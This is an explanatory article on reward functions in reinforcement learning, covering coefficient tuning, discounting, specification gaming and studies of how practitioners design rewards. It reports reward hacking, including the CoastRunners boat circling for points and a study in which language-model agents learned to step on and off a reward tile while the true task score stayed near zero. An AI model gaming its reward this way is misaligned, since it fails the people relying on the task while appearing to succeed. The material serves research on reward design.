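# Reward hacking and the tuning of reward functions by intuition in reinforcement learning

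## Reward functions, their coefficients and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by acting, receiving a number called a reward after each action, and shifting towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Engineers use it to train walking robots, game players, driving software and large language models. Often a person writes the rule that produces the reward and chooses its coefficients, such as how much to add for speed and how much to subtract for a collision. When the trained system behaves badly, the easiest fix is to change a coefficient and train again. That habit can lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores highly under the rule but fails the purpose the rule was meant to serve. It can also hide a fault elsewhere, for instance in the simulator or the learning algorithm. Researchers disagree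 about whether to tune rewards this way at all, and much of the disagreement is about whether a reward coefficient is part of the statement of the task or one more setting of the training process.

### The training loop

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as joint angles, a camera image or the position of the pieces on a board, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and today it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single race or drive.

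Training increases the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, and a reward that looks sensible at each step can still give bad behavior a higher return. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, compare two cars. One earns +1 for progress on each of four steps and −1 for crashing on the fifth, so its return is +3. The other stays parked and gets 0, so the car that crashes has the higher return even though nobody wants a crash.

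Most learning algorithms also shrink later rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future, which gives the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Because outcomes are partly random, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average of G over many episodes. Small changes in γ greatly change the horizon. For a car that acts ten times a second, Knox calculates that a reward falls to a tenth of its value after 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99, and nearly four minutes at 0.999.

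A discount factor can be part of the task or part of the algorithm, and the same symbol is used for both. In the task, it sets how much a later success is worth. In the algorithm, a lower value makes learning steadier, but the agent then optimizes something other than the task's own return. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test worlds from the company DeepMind, separates the two uses. Its worlds apply no discounting, while the agents discount as "an optimization trick".

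Around this loop sits a pipeline, and a person makes choices in every part of it:

- the environment, often a simulator, with its physics, its starting positions and its limit on episode length
- the observations, meaning what the agent can sense and how precisely
- the reward function
- the learning algorithm
- the hyperparameters, which are settings of that algorithm fixed before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the policy)
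- the evaluation, by which the designer judges the result

Even a toy problem involves many of these choices. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trains agents on a five-by-five grid for 500,000 steps with PPO, a common algorithm. The learning rate is 0.0003, the algorithm goes over each batch of 2,048 steps four times, a bonus weighted 0.01 keeps the actions varied, and episodes stop at 200 steps. "Learner" here means everything that turns a reward into a policy, that is, the algorithm and its hyperparameters, network and training length. A fault in any part of the pipeline looks the same to the designer, because in each case the agent does the wrong thing.

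### Rewards as weighted sums

A robot that only had to move forward could have a reward with one term. Real designs have many, because the designer also wants the robot to stay upright, save energy and not shake itself to pieces. The usual solution is to score each wish separately and add up the scores:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each rᵢ is a reward term and each wᵢ is its coefficient, or weight. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) splits the terms for a four-legged robot into a task part, which rewards following the commanded speed and turning rate, and a style part, which discourages bouncing, rolling, high torques and abrupt changes in action.

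The weights can span seven orders of magnitude. For three four-legged robots made by Unitree, *Bridging the Gap* (2026) gives 1.5 for tracking the commanded horizontal speed, 0.75 for tracking the turning rate, −2.0 for vertical motion, −0.0002 for torque and −0.00000025 for joint acceleration. These weights don't rank the terms by importance, because they multiply quantities on different scales. The speed weight multiplies a score between 0 and 1, so the speed term can never exceed 1.5. The torque weight multiplies a sum of squares. If twelve joints each exert 20 newton-metres, that sum is 4,800 and the penalty is 0.96, enough to cancel most of the reward for walking at the right speed.

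The width of a reward term's bell curve also matters, not just its coefficient. *Bridging the Gap* uses a wide curve for its speed score, so an error of 0.1 metres per second leaves 96% of the score. *Around the World* (2026), on a quadruped that weighs 270 grams, uses the same formula with a much narrower curve, and the same error leaves 14%. Its coefficient is 3.0, twice the one in *Bridging the Gap*, but at that error the term contributes less than a third as much to the reward.

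The weights also don't transfer well between robots or settings. *Bridging the Gap* has a separate list for the Unitree G1, a humanoid, with 1.0 for speed, 2.0 for turning and −200 for an episode that ends in failure. According to *Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy For Whole-body Manipulation and Locomotion Skills* (2025), the terms that smooth the motion of a legged robot with an arm need tuning for each such robot. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) scales its weights with the time step. It also starts the smoothing terms at zero and raises them over the first 10,000 training steps, so the reward function changes during training.

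Designers add some terms only to prevent behaviour they don't want. A standard reward function for a simulated one-legged hopper rewards staying up and moving forward and penalizes effort. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) adds a fourth term to stop the hopper from travelling with its knee bent backwards.

Driving rewards have the same structure. Current systems typically use a weighted linear combination, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which adds that too many terms make tuning harder and can obscure the main task. Most designers set their weights by trial and error, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that driving lacks intuitive guidelines for balancing the objectives. Any set of weights commits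 the designer to a trade-off, intended or not. Knox lists a published reward for crossing road intersections that gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. Ignoring the small time cost, crossing has a higher expected return than staying put whenever the collision risk is below one in eleven, a threshold I doubt anyone would choose as a safety target.

### Task metric, proxy reward and shaping reward

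The designer needs a task metric, a way to judge the trained agent that does not depend on the reward, such as laps completed, parcels delivered or kilometres per collision. Leike and colleagues built this separation into their gridworlds. Each one has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures how well it does what the designers wanted. Outside test worlds, a performance function is seldom written down.

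A proxy reward stands in for what the designer wants and can differ from it. Proxies are just as common with language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how developers build them from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check an answer. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts the ways a proxy can be wrong, and its first category, *misweighting*, is closest to coefficient tuning. A misweighted proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions, for example by giving hard acceleration too little weight relative to commute time. In an *ontological* error, the proxy measures a different quantity from the one intended, and in a *scope* error, it measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as traffic speed only near a merge. For five of nine proxies of these types, agents trained on the proxy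 did worse on the true reward.

Designers add shaping rewards to make learning faster, not because they value the rewarded behaviour for itself. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives examples such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. These hints about how to drive can be wrong. A penalty on lane changes, for instance, also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged. But an ordinary weighted sum mixes shaping terms with outcome terms, and it can be hard to tell them apart when nobody has written down the true objective.

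### Reward hacking

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the race and had included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way round the course.

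Nothing in that reward measured progress round the course, so no coefficient had a bad value in the usual sense. OpenAI used a score that others had designed for human players. Lowering the points per target to stop the boat looping would only have scaled down the whole reward, leaving the best policy unchanged.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post, reported around 60 examples of behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term "specification gaming" is now a synonym for reward hacking. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, an agent that learned from human judgements of its grasping hovered between the camera and the object, so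 that it appeared to be holding the object. A simulated walker exploited a flaw in the simulator's physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

This old collection established that the same kind of failure can have many causes. Krakovna and colleagues trace cases to careless shaping (as with the CoastRunners boat), a forgotten condition in the description of the outcome, an inaccurate reward learned from people, and simulator bugs. They also discuss the possibility that an agent in the real world could tamper with the reward itself. Reweighting the reward addresses some of these problems better than others. A penalty on sliding might get the walker back on its feet, but it wouldn't correct the simulator's physics. The collection doesn't show how often reward hacking happens, because *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the underlying list,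 restricts it to clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely poor.

A recent experiment repeats the boat example with language models. It uses one of the DeepMind gridworlds, a small square track on which every step loses 1 point and entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction earns 3. The hidden performance function counts net clockwise movement. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of this track and trained them on the visible reward. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. At the two largest sizes, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward reached about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, against a maximum of about 50 for driving laps. These models showed no such gap before training.

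Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration, saying that the models never tried driving laps. I think the rewards explain at least as much. Stepping on and off a tile nets 1 point every two steps. A full lap passes eight cells, four of them arrows, and nets 4 points every eight steps, the same rate. Their results are consistent with this, since a larger model that drove laps without any training on the track had a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Even a learner that had tried both behaviours would have found almost no difference in reward between them.

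*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward function *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward function. The paper's example is a robot that can clean any or all of three rooms. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the proxy's weights are wrong, but no selection of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy while being worth less. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the error is large enough to reverse a choice. Cleaning the first two rooms earns 2 points under the proxy and cleaning only the third earns 1, but their true values are 2.5 and 3, so the pair is hackable.

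Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. Practically every handmade reward is hackable by this standard, so the label is of limited use to a designer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that a pair being hackable does not settle whether the policy that training produces is any good. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. The looser sense of reward hacking, scoring highly on the reward while failing at its purpose, is enough for most of what follows.

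Goal misgeneralisation is a related but distinct failure in which the reward is correct but the agent still pursues a different goal in new situations.

### A worked example: the finishing bonus

Suppose a designer wants to repair a CoastRunners-like reward by adding a bonus for finishing. With invented numbers, a boat can circle among the targets and earn 0.3 a step for all 500 steps of an episode, or it can follow the course, earn 0.2 a step for 100 steps, and then finish, which earns a bonus B and ends the episode. How large must B be for finishing to earn more than circling?

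Without discounting, circling returns 0.3 × 500 = 150 and finishing returns 0.2 × 100 + B = 20 + B. Finishing returns more only if B exceeds 130.

With γ = 0.99, a constant reward c over n steps has a discounted return of c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so circling now returns 29.8 and the 100 steps along the course return 12.7. The bonus B comes after those 100 steps, so it is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. Finishing has the higher return if 12.7 + 0.366B exceeds 29.8, which requires B to be more than about 47.

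| Discount factor γ | Return from circling | Return from the course, without bonus | Smallest B for which finishing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 150 | 20 | 130 |
| 0.999 | 118.1 | 19.0 | 109 |
| 0.99 | 29.8 | 12.7 | 47 |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 342 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | about 37,650 |

As discounting gets stronger, the threshold falls and then rises sharply. Mild discounting removes most of the value of the circling boat's later laps, which favors the boat that finishes. Strong discounting also makes the finishing bonus almost worthless, because it is 100 steps away.

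If the designer sets B = 60 and γ = 0.99, finishing is the better policy, and the boat finishes if training goes well. But the reward still misstates the task, because circling has the higher undiscounted return, 150 to 80, and the discount factor hides this error. If a colleague later raises γ to 0.999 for an unrelated reason, circling becomes the best policy again. Changing the limit on episode length can cause a similar problem. If episodes run for 1,000 steps, the undiscounted threshold for B rises from 130 to 280, while the threshold at γ = 0.99 barely changes.

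All these thresholds concern the best possible policy, which a learner may not find. Early in training the boat moves more or less at random, and if it never completes the course, it never receives the bonus, however large. If the boat still circles at B = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, where finishing already yields a far higher return than circling, raising B to 2,000 won't help.

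## Why practitioners adjust reward coefficients by feel

Most designers don't calculate a threshold like the one for the finishing bonus before they train. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 people from two large companies' AI research divisions and two US universities who had designed a reward function in the previous year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error, which meant training an agent, looking at the result, changing the reward and training again. The sample is small, but when Knox and colleagues audited driving research, they found the same method in every publication they covered.

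Respondents to the survey also described how they design reward functions, and most questions allowed several answers. Fifteen had started from intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 from a reward that someone else had written, and 10 by specifying a performance objective. To judge a reward, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance metric. Only two scored example trajectories, meaning recorded or imagined runs. Scoring examples doesn't require training an agent, and it would catch a reward function that gives a crashing car more than a parked one.

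When the agent's performance stalled at a poor level, 13 respondents changed the reward and 11 changed the learning algorithm or its hyperparameters. Seven changed the reward to close a loophole that the agent was exploiting. So more respondents changed the reward to fix stalled learning than to stop reward hacking.

### The Hungry Thirsty study

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people at work. They recruited from four US research universities and counted as an expert anyone who had researched reinforcement learning methods, used them in research, or passed a class that covered them in depth. The group consisted of one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Some of them had less experience than "expert" suggests, and none was a full-time engineer.

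The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with a few internal walls, food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking works only at the water and ends thirst, which then returns with 10% probability on each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so a good agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

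A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each state: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. The numbers [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order, reproduce the task metric exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from that reward.

Each session took an hour. Participants chose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters in a programming notebook, and talked aloud as they worked. To avoid steering them towards the reward, the researchers randomised whether the reward or the algorithm came first in the notebook. During training, the notebook plotted the task metric, which most designers cannot watch, along with the return under the participant's own reward and a heat map of where the agent spent its time.

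Each participant had to train at least three agents and, after 55 minutes, submit one combination of reward, algorithm and hyperparameters. The researchers paid each participant $40, plus $10 if an agent they trained from the submission ranked in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

All but two participants tried more than one reward, and the average was 4.1. Almost everyone (97%) shaped the reward, although the task didn't require it. This was reasonable, because a reward for drinking or a penalty for hunger lets many algorithms learn this task faster, and the bonus depended on cumulative performance. But shaping also gave participants more ways to misstate the task.

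Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by computing its best policy with value iteration, a method that works from a full description of the environment and needs no trial and error. They counted a reward as valid if that policy did as well on the task metric as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid. With food and water in opposite corners, the furthest apart they can be, only 14 (47%) were valid. A better algorithm or longer training would not have fixed the others, because even the best policy under those rewards did worse on the task metric.

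Booth and colleagues also report that 15 participants overfitted their rewards, out of 22 who tried several and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout. The researchers retrained each participant's rewards with three standard learners and counted the submission as overfitted if a discarded reward clearly beat it under any of them. I would not rely heavily on this figure. The margin required was 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four steps per 200-step episode. The test also leaves out the participant's own learner, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited one learner too well from a reward that was a poor choice. A stricter count, which averages performance over the three learners, gives 11 of 24. Since the bonus went to a combination of reward and learner, participants had good reason to fit one to the other. The same paper tests overfitting more directly in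 its computational experiments.

### Folklore, guesses and reasons

Booth and colleagues identified six strategies in the transcripts: folklore, intuition, trial and error, testing a hypothesis, random choice and reasoning. Participants often switched between them. Two participants used different strategies to set the scaling factor, which multiplies the whole reward. P25 relied on folklore, having heard that reward scaling was "pretty important". P27 reasoned that the factor should be very large because the agent might seldom find food.

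Some evidence supports the folklore. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) multiplied rewards by various constants and found that this could change the results a great deal, in one case stopping learning altogether. The effects were inconsistent across tasks and constants, so knowing that scale matters doesn't tell a designer whether to raise or lower it. Scaling the whole reward doesn't change the best policy, as with the CoastRunners targets, but it does change the size of the numbers the learner uses to compute its updates.

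P20's session may be an example. This participant tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 fed steps per episode when the researchers used it to train an agent with the DDQN algorithm. The participant submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which has similar proportions but is about a hundred times larger, and it gave 0.2 fed steps per episode with the same algorithm. The proportions also differ somewhat, so scale may not explain the whole drop.

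About half of the participants named an error at least once before they changed the reward, so "by feel" doesn't fairly describe everything they did. P5, for instance, noticed that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty also penalises the agent on its way back to the water. Others chose numbers with little basis. P28 set three of the four numbers by comparing states and gave the last "some arbitrary small value".

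### Ranking states instead of returns

Participants most often set each state's reward by judging how good that state was. Booth and colleagues heard this from 83% of participants, while 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over time. One participant, P25, decided that being fed and not thirsty was best (1.0), that being hungry and thirsty was worst (−1.0), and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and so chose the rewards [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. These values are reasonable judgments of individual states, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

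A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that food and water are nine steps apart, the furthest they can be on the smaller grid. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so one round of feeding takes about ten steps of eating at 1.0, nine steps of walking to the water at −1.0, and nine steps of walking back at 0.3:

(10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 + 9 × 0.3) / 28 ≈ 0.13 per step

An agent that stays at the water gets a reward of about 0.3 per step. P25 gives a higher reward for eating than for drinking, but the agent can eat only part of the time and loses reward on the walk.

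This approximation ignores discounting, the step spent drinking and, more seriously, thirst that returns on the way to the food. The chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%. If the agent turns back whenever it becomes thirsty, the average for the feeding policy falls slightly below zero. The table gives this fuller estimate for three rewards, with food and water either three or nine steps apart.

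| Reward | Staying at the water | Feeding, three steps apart | Feeding, nine steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| P25 [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| P23 [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Feeding is the best strategy at either distance when the reward is the task metric, but only when the food is close under P25's or P23's reward. The notebook drew new positions for food and water each time a participant trained an agent, so a participant who happened to get layouts with close food could watch the agent eat and conclude that the reward was right.

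Knowing that rewards accumulate doesn't help much if practitioners don't calculate the totals. P23 saw the danger of a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, saying it was "not the way to go" because the agent would rather collect it at the water than look for food. P23's reward function still gave 0.5 for that state. Booth and colleagues found the function valid when food and water were in adjacent corners but invalid when they were in opposite corners.

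A good reward function can also look wrong to someone who ranks states by how desirable they are. Singh, Lewis and Barto, who introduced the task in 2009, searched for the best reward in a version of the task that never ends and found [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It gives 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty.

Booth and colleagues conclude that participants wrote invalid rewards mainly because they neglected how rewards accumulate. The researchers measured how often participants ranked states and how often their rewards failed, but inferred the link between the two from the transcripts. They did not test that link by giving one group of participants help with adding up returns.

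Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) ran something closer to an experiment in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, some written by Booth's participants and others rescaled versions of those. They also showed them 12 example runs, ranked from best to worst, and asked which function in each pair fitted the ranking better. The practitioners picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. One complained that it was very hard to look at a reward function and guess what would happen.

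When the practitioners also saw a score for how closely the returns under each reward matched the ranking, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The researchers had produced the ranking from the task metric, so the score nearly revealed the correct answer. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence about human judgement than the 65% result. Six participants spent longer choosing without the score and still did worse.

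### The reward is easy to read and easy to edit

Ranking states explains why people write bad rewards, but not why they change the reward when something goes wrong. The usual explanations for that are inferences, because neither study included a question about why participants changed the reward instead of something else.

Practitioners probably adjust reward coefficients by feel partly because the coefficients resemble instructions. When training a car to drive, a collision penalty of −10 looks like an instruction not to crash, and if the car still crashes, −20 looks like a firmer one. A learning rate of 0.0003 has no such meaning, so someone trying to prevent crashes by changing hyperparameters has no obvious place to start.

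Hyperparameters are also unpleasant to tune. Andrew Ng, whose collaborators have trained helicopters and four-legged robots, complains in *The Trouble With Reinforcement Learning* that poor settings seem to make training 100 times slower, if it converges at all. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, he estimates that they make it three to ten times slower. The survey only weakly supports the plausible idea that designers therefore leave these settings alone and edit the reward, the one part of the pipeline written in terms of the task. When training plateaued, almost as many respondents changed the learner as changed the reward.

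Reusing published reward functions probably adds to the habit, because the designer inherits coefficients that somebody else chose for another learner and perhaps another robot. There may be no record of why a weight is 0.75 and not 0.5, so changing it doesn't feel like overriding a deliberate choice.

The feedback from training also encourages designers to adjust coefficients by feel. Each time a designer edits a coefficient and retrains, the new agent behaves differently from the old one. A car might take a wider line or a robot might lift its feet higher, and the designer credits the edit, even though retraining without it would also have produced a different agent.

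### How noise rewards tinkering

Training involves many random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the agent's early actions, which are determined by a number called the random seed. Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with the same algorithm and hyperparameters, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different methods.

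In 2017, researchers seldom ran enough random seeds to tell whether a change had helped or the results differed by chance. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, and so had Henderson and colleagues' own paper. Someone who compares one run before editing a reward coefficient with one run after has even less evidence of whether the edit helped.

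Suppose a designer trains one agent on each of five equally good variants of a reward. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 20 points on the task metric, the best of the five can be expected to score about 23 points above the true average, because the expected maximum of five draws from a bell curve is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The designer sees a 23-point improvement that the coefficients seem to have caused, but has learned nothing about rewards because the difference is due to chance.

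| Variants tried, all equally good | Lead of the best, one run each | Lead of the best, average of five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 23 | 10 |
| 10 | 31 | 14 |
| 20 | 37 | 17 |

The illusory lead grows with the number of variants a designer tries. The average participant in Hungry Thirsty tried about four. The standard deviation of 20 is invented, and the lead is proportional to it.

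*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a general version of this result for language-model systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the best. It also covers the case where the candidate changes are harmful, which matters for anyone who keeps an edit whenever the score goes up. Suppose an edit lowers the true score by 20 points, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 20 points. The edit will look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, the apparent gain will average about 10 points, and the designer will keep the edit.

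The same bias appears in published comparisons of hyperparameters. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated each setting's true performance from 250 runs, then tested what happens when researchers pick the best setting using fewer runs. With ten seeds or fewer, which the paper describes as common, the usual selection method made the results look too good. Trying more settings makes the bias worse. The same mechanism applies whether the number being tuned is a learning rate or a reward coefficient. Nobody has compared designers who face noisy training with designers who don't, so the claim that noise keeps designers adjusting coefficients is still an inference.

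For language models, the test alone can make scores noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine already trained models on mathematics tests with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on tests of 30 and 40 questions, where one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models by reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) recalls an evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500.

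Larger tests don't remove the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its authors had been drawing conclusions from differences too small to detect. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the usual error margin was 3.4 points, and variation between training runs was roughly twice that.

But some training is much steadier. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and repeated its main runs with three seeds. The standard deviation was about half a point or less at 32 billion parameters, and between 0.7 and 1 point at 7 billion. With a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five equally good variants would typically score only about 0.6 points above their average. A five-point gain from an edit would then be hard to dismiss as luck, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread.

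The remedy is to train again with the winning reward, using new seeds. If its lead came from luck, its score will fall back towards the average. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a version of this for comparing algorithms: choose the best hyperparameters first, then run each algorithm at least 15 more times with those settings. If the standard deviation between runs is 20 points, a designer would need about 16 runs of each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points, and about 63 for a difference of 10. On the machine that Booth and colleagues used, a full PPO run of Hungry Thirsty took seven minutes, so 16 runs of each of two rewards would take almost four hours, far longer than the 55 minutes their participants had.

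## The case for tuning the reward to the learner

The Hungry Thirsty sessions show how badly people can adjust rewards by feel, but they don't show that the reward should stay fixed. Some researchers defend changing it because practical learners often explore too little, plan too few steps ahead or run out of training time, and so fail to find the best policy for the reward they receive. The designer wants the trained policy to do well on the task metric, and training on another reward may achieve this better than training on the metric itself. If so, a reward coefficient is part of the solution, like a learning rate, and the designer can legitimately adjust it to suit the learner.

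### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into an optimisation problem. Later papers write it as:

R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[F(A(R))]

- 𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration, such as every choice of weights for a fixed list of terms.
- A is the learner. It takes a reward function R, trains in the environment and returns a policy, A(R).
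- F, the fitness, gives that policy a score. In the terms used so far, F is the task metric.
- E is the average over everything random, including the seed and the starting position. Singh and colleagues also average over a range of environments.
- The argmax is the R that makes this average highest, and R* is its name.

The formula includes the learner, so a designer who switches algorithms or halves the training time has to solve for R* again and may get a different answer. The formula does not require R* to resemble F. If the learner always found the best policy for any reward, and F were a sum of rewards, then setting R equal to F would be optimal. Real learners fall short of that. The boat, for example, never reached its finishing bonus.

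Booth and colleagues' validity test for Hungry Thirsty in effect replaced A with a perfect learner. A reward can pass that test and still be useless to a particular learner. Another can train a limited learner well despite failing the test, and people who treat the reward as part of the solution would accept it.

### Rewarding the agent for drinking

Singh and colleagues solved the problem by brute force for Hungry Thirsty, in which the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each agent ran for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food and water in two randomly chosen corners. It learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the discounted return from each action in each situation. They tried 3,240 reward functions. For each one, they also tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration and kept the best result, so that no reward function ranked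 lower merely because the settings suited another.

Many of these rewards produced fitter agents than any reward that depended on hunger alone. The simplest hunger-only reward, a positive number when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best reward, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], penalises a hungry agent by 0.04 more when it is also thirsty. This rewards the agent for drinking, although drinking doesn't directly increase fitness. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward had a positive difference here, and fitness peaked sharply when the difference was 0.04. When the reward for relieving thirst was too high, agents avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

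P25, the participant whose reward kept the agent at the water, had the same idea, but the corresponding difference in that reward was 1.3, more than thirty times as large, with the same top value of 1.0. The sign also matters, because under the reward that the search found, an agent that stays at the water gets at most −0.01 a step, so staying lowers its total reward.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the plainest reward failed because it did too little to encourage exploration. Their agents started with value estimates close to zero. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −0.05 on every step adds up to a discounted total of −5, so actions the agent has tried soon look worse than untried ones, and it goes on to try the others. If every hungry step gives a reward of zero, tried and untried actions look alike until the agent happens to eat.

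The experiment can't rule out the objection that the designer should have raised the starting estimates and left the reward alone, because the starting estimates were the same throughout. But it does show that exploration wasn't the only benefit. Some of the hunger-only rewards gave negative values for hungry steps, and the best of these still did worse than rewards that took account of thirst.

A second experiment widened the gap between reward and fitness. Two boxes held food, which escaped unless the agent ate on the step after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness in that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave −0.01 for opening a box while hungry and −0.05 for other hungry steps. Agents trained on it learned to open boxes before food appeared and could eat as soon as it did, while agents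 trained on the fitness-based reward had to start learning at step 10,000.

### How the benefit depends on the learner's limits

If tuned rewards help because learners are limited, the benefit should shrink as the limits go away. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this with a simulated bird that looked for worms in three dead-end corridors on a three-by-three grid. The bird could see the worm but planned only d steps ahead. When the worm was further away than that, every move had the same estimated value, so the bird moved at random.

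The researchers added a second reward term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. This term rewards the bird for doing what it hasn't done recently, which makes it search the corridors systematically. They then looked for the best weights at each planning depth. At depth 0 the bird didn't plan, and no reward helped. At depth 8 or more it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and no reward did better than a plain reward for eating. Between those depths the extra term helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

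Three other experiments kept the planning depth unlimited and restricted what the bird could see or model. In the first, the bird couldn't see the worm until it was standing on it. In the second, it couldn't tell apart two positions in a dark room. In the third, a fan blew it away from the worm in a way its model of the world couldn't represent. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps. The comparison agent in the last column remembers where it has looked for the hidden worm, and in the other two environments it walks around the part it can't model.

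| Environment | Random actions | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

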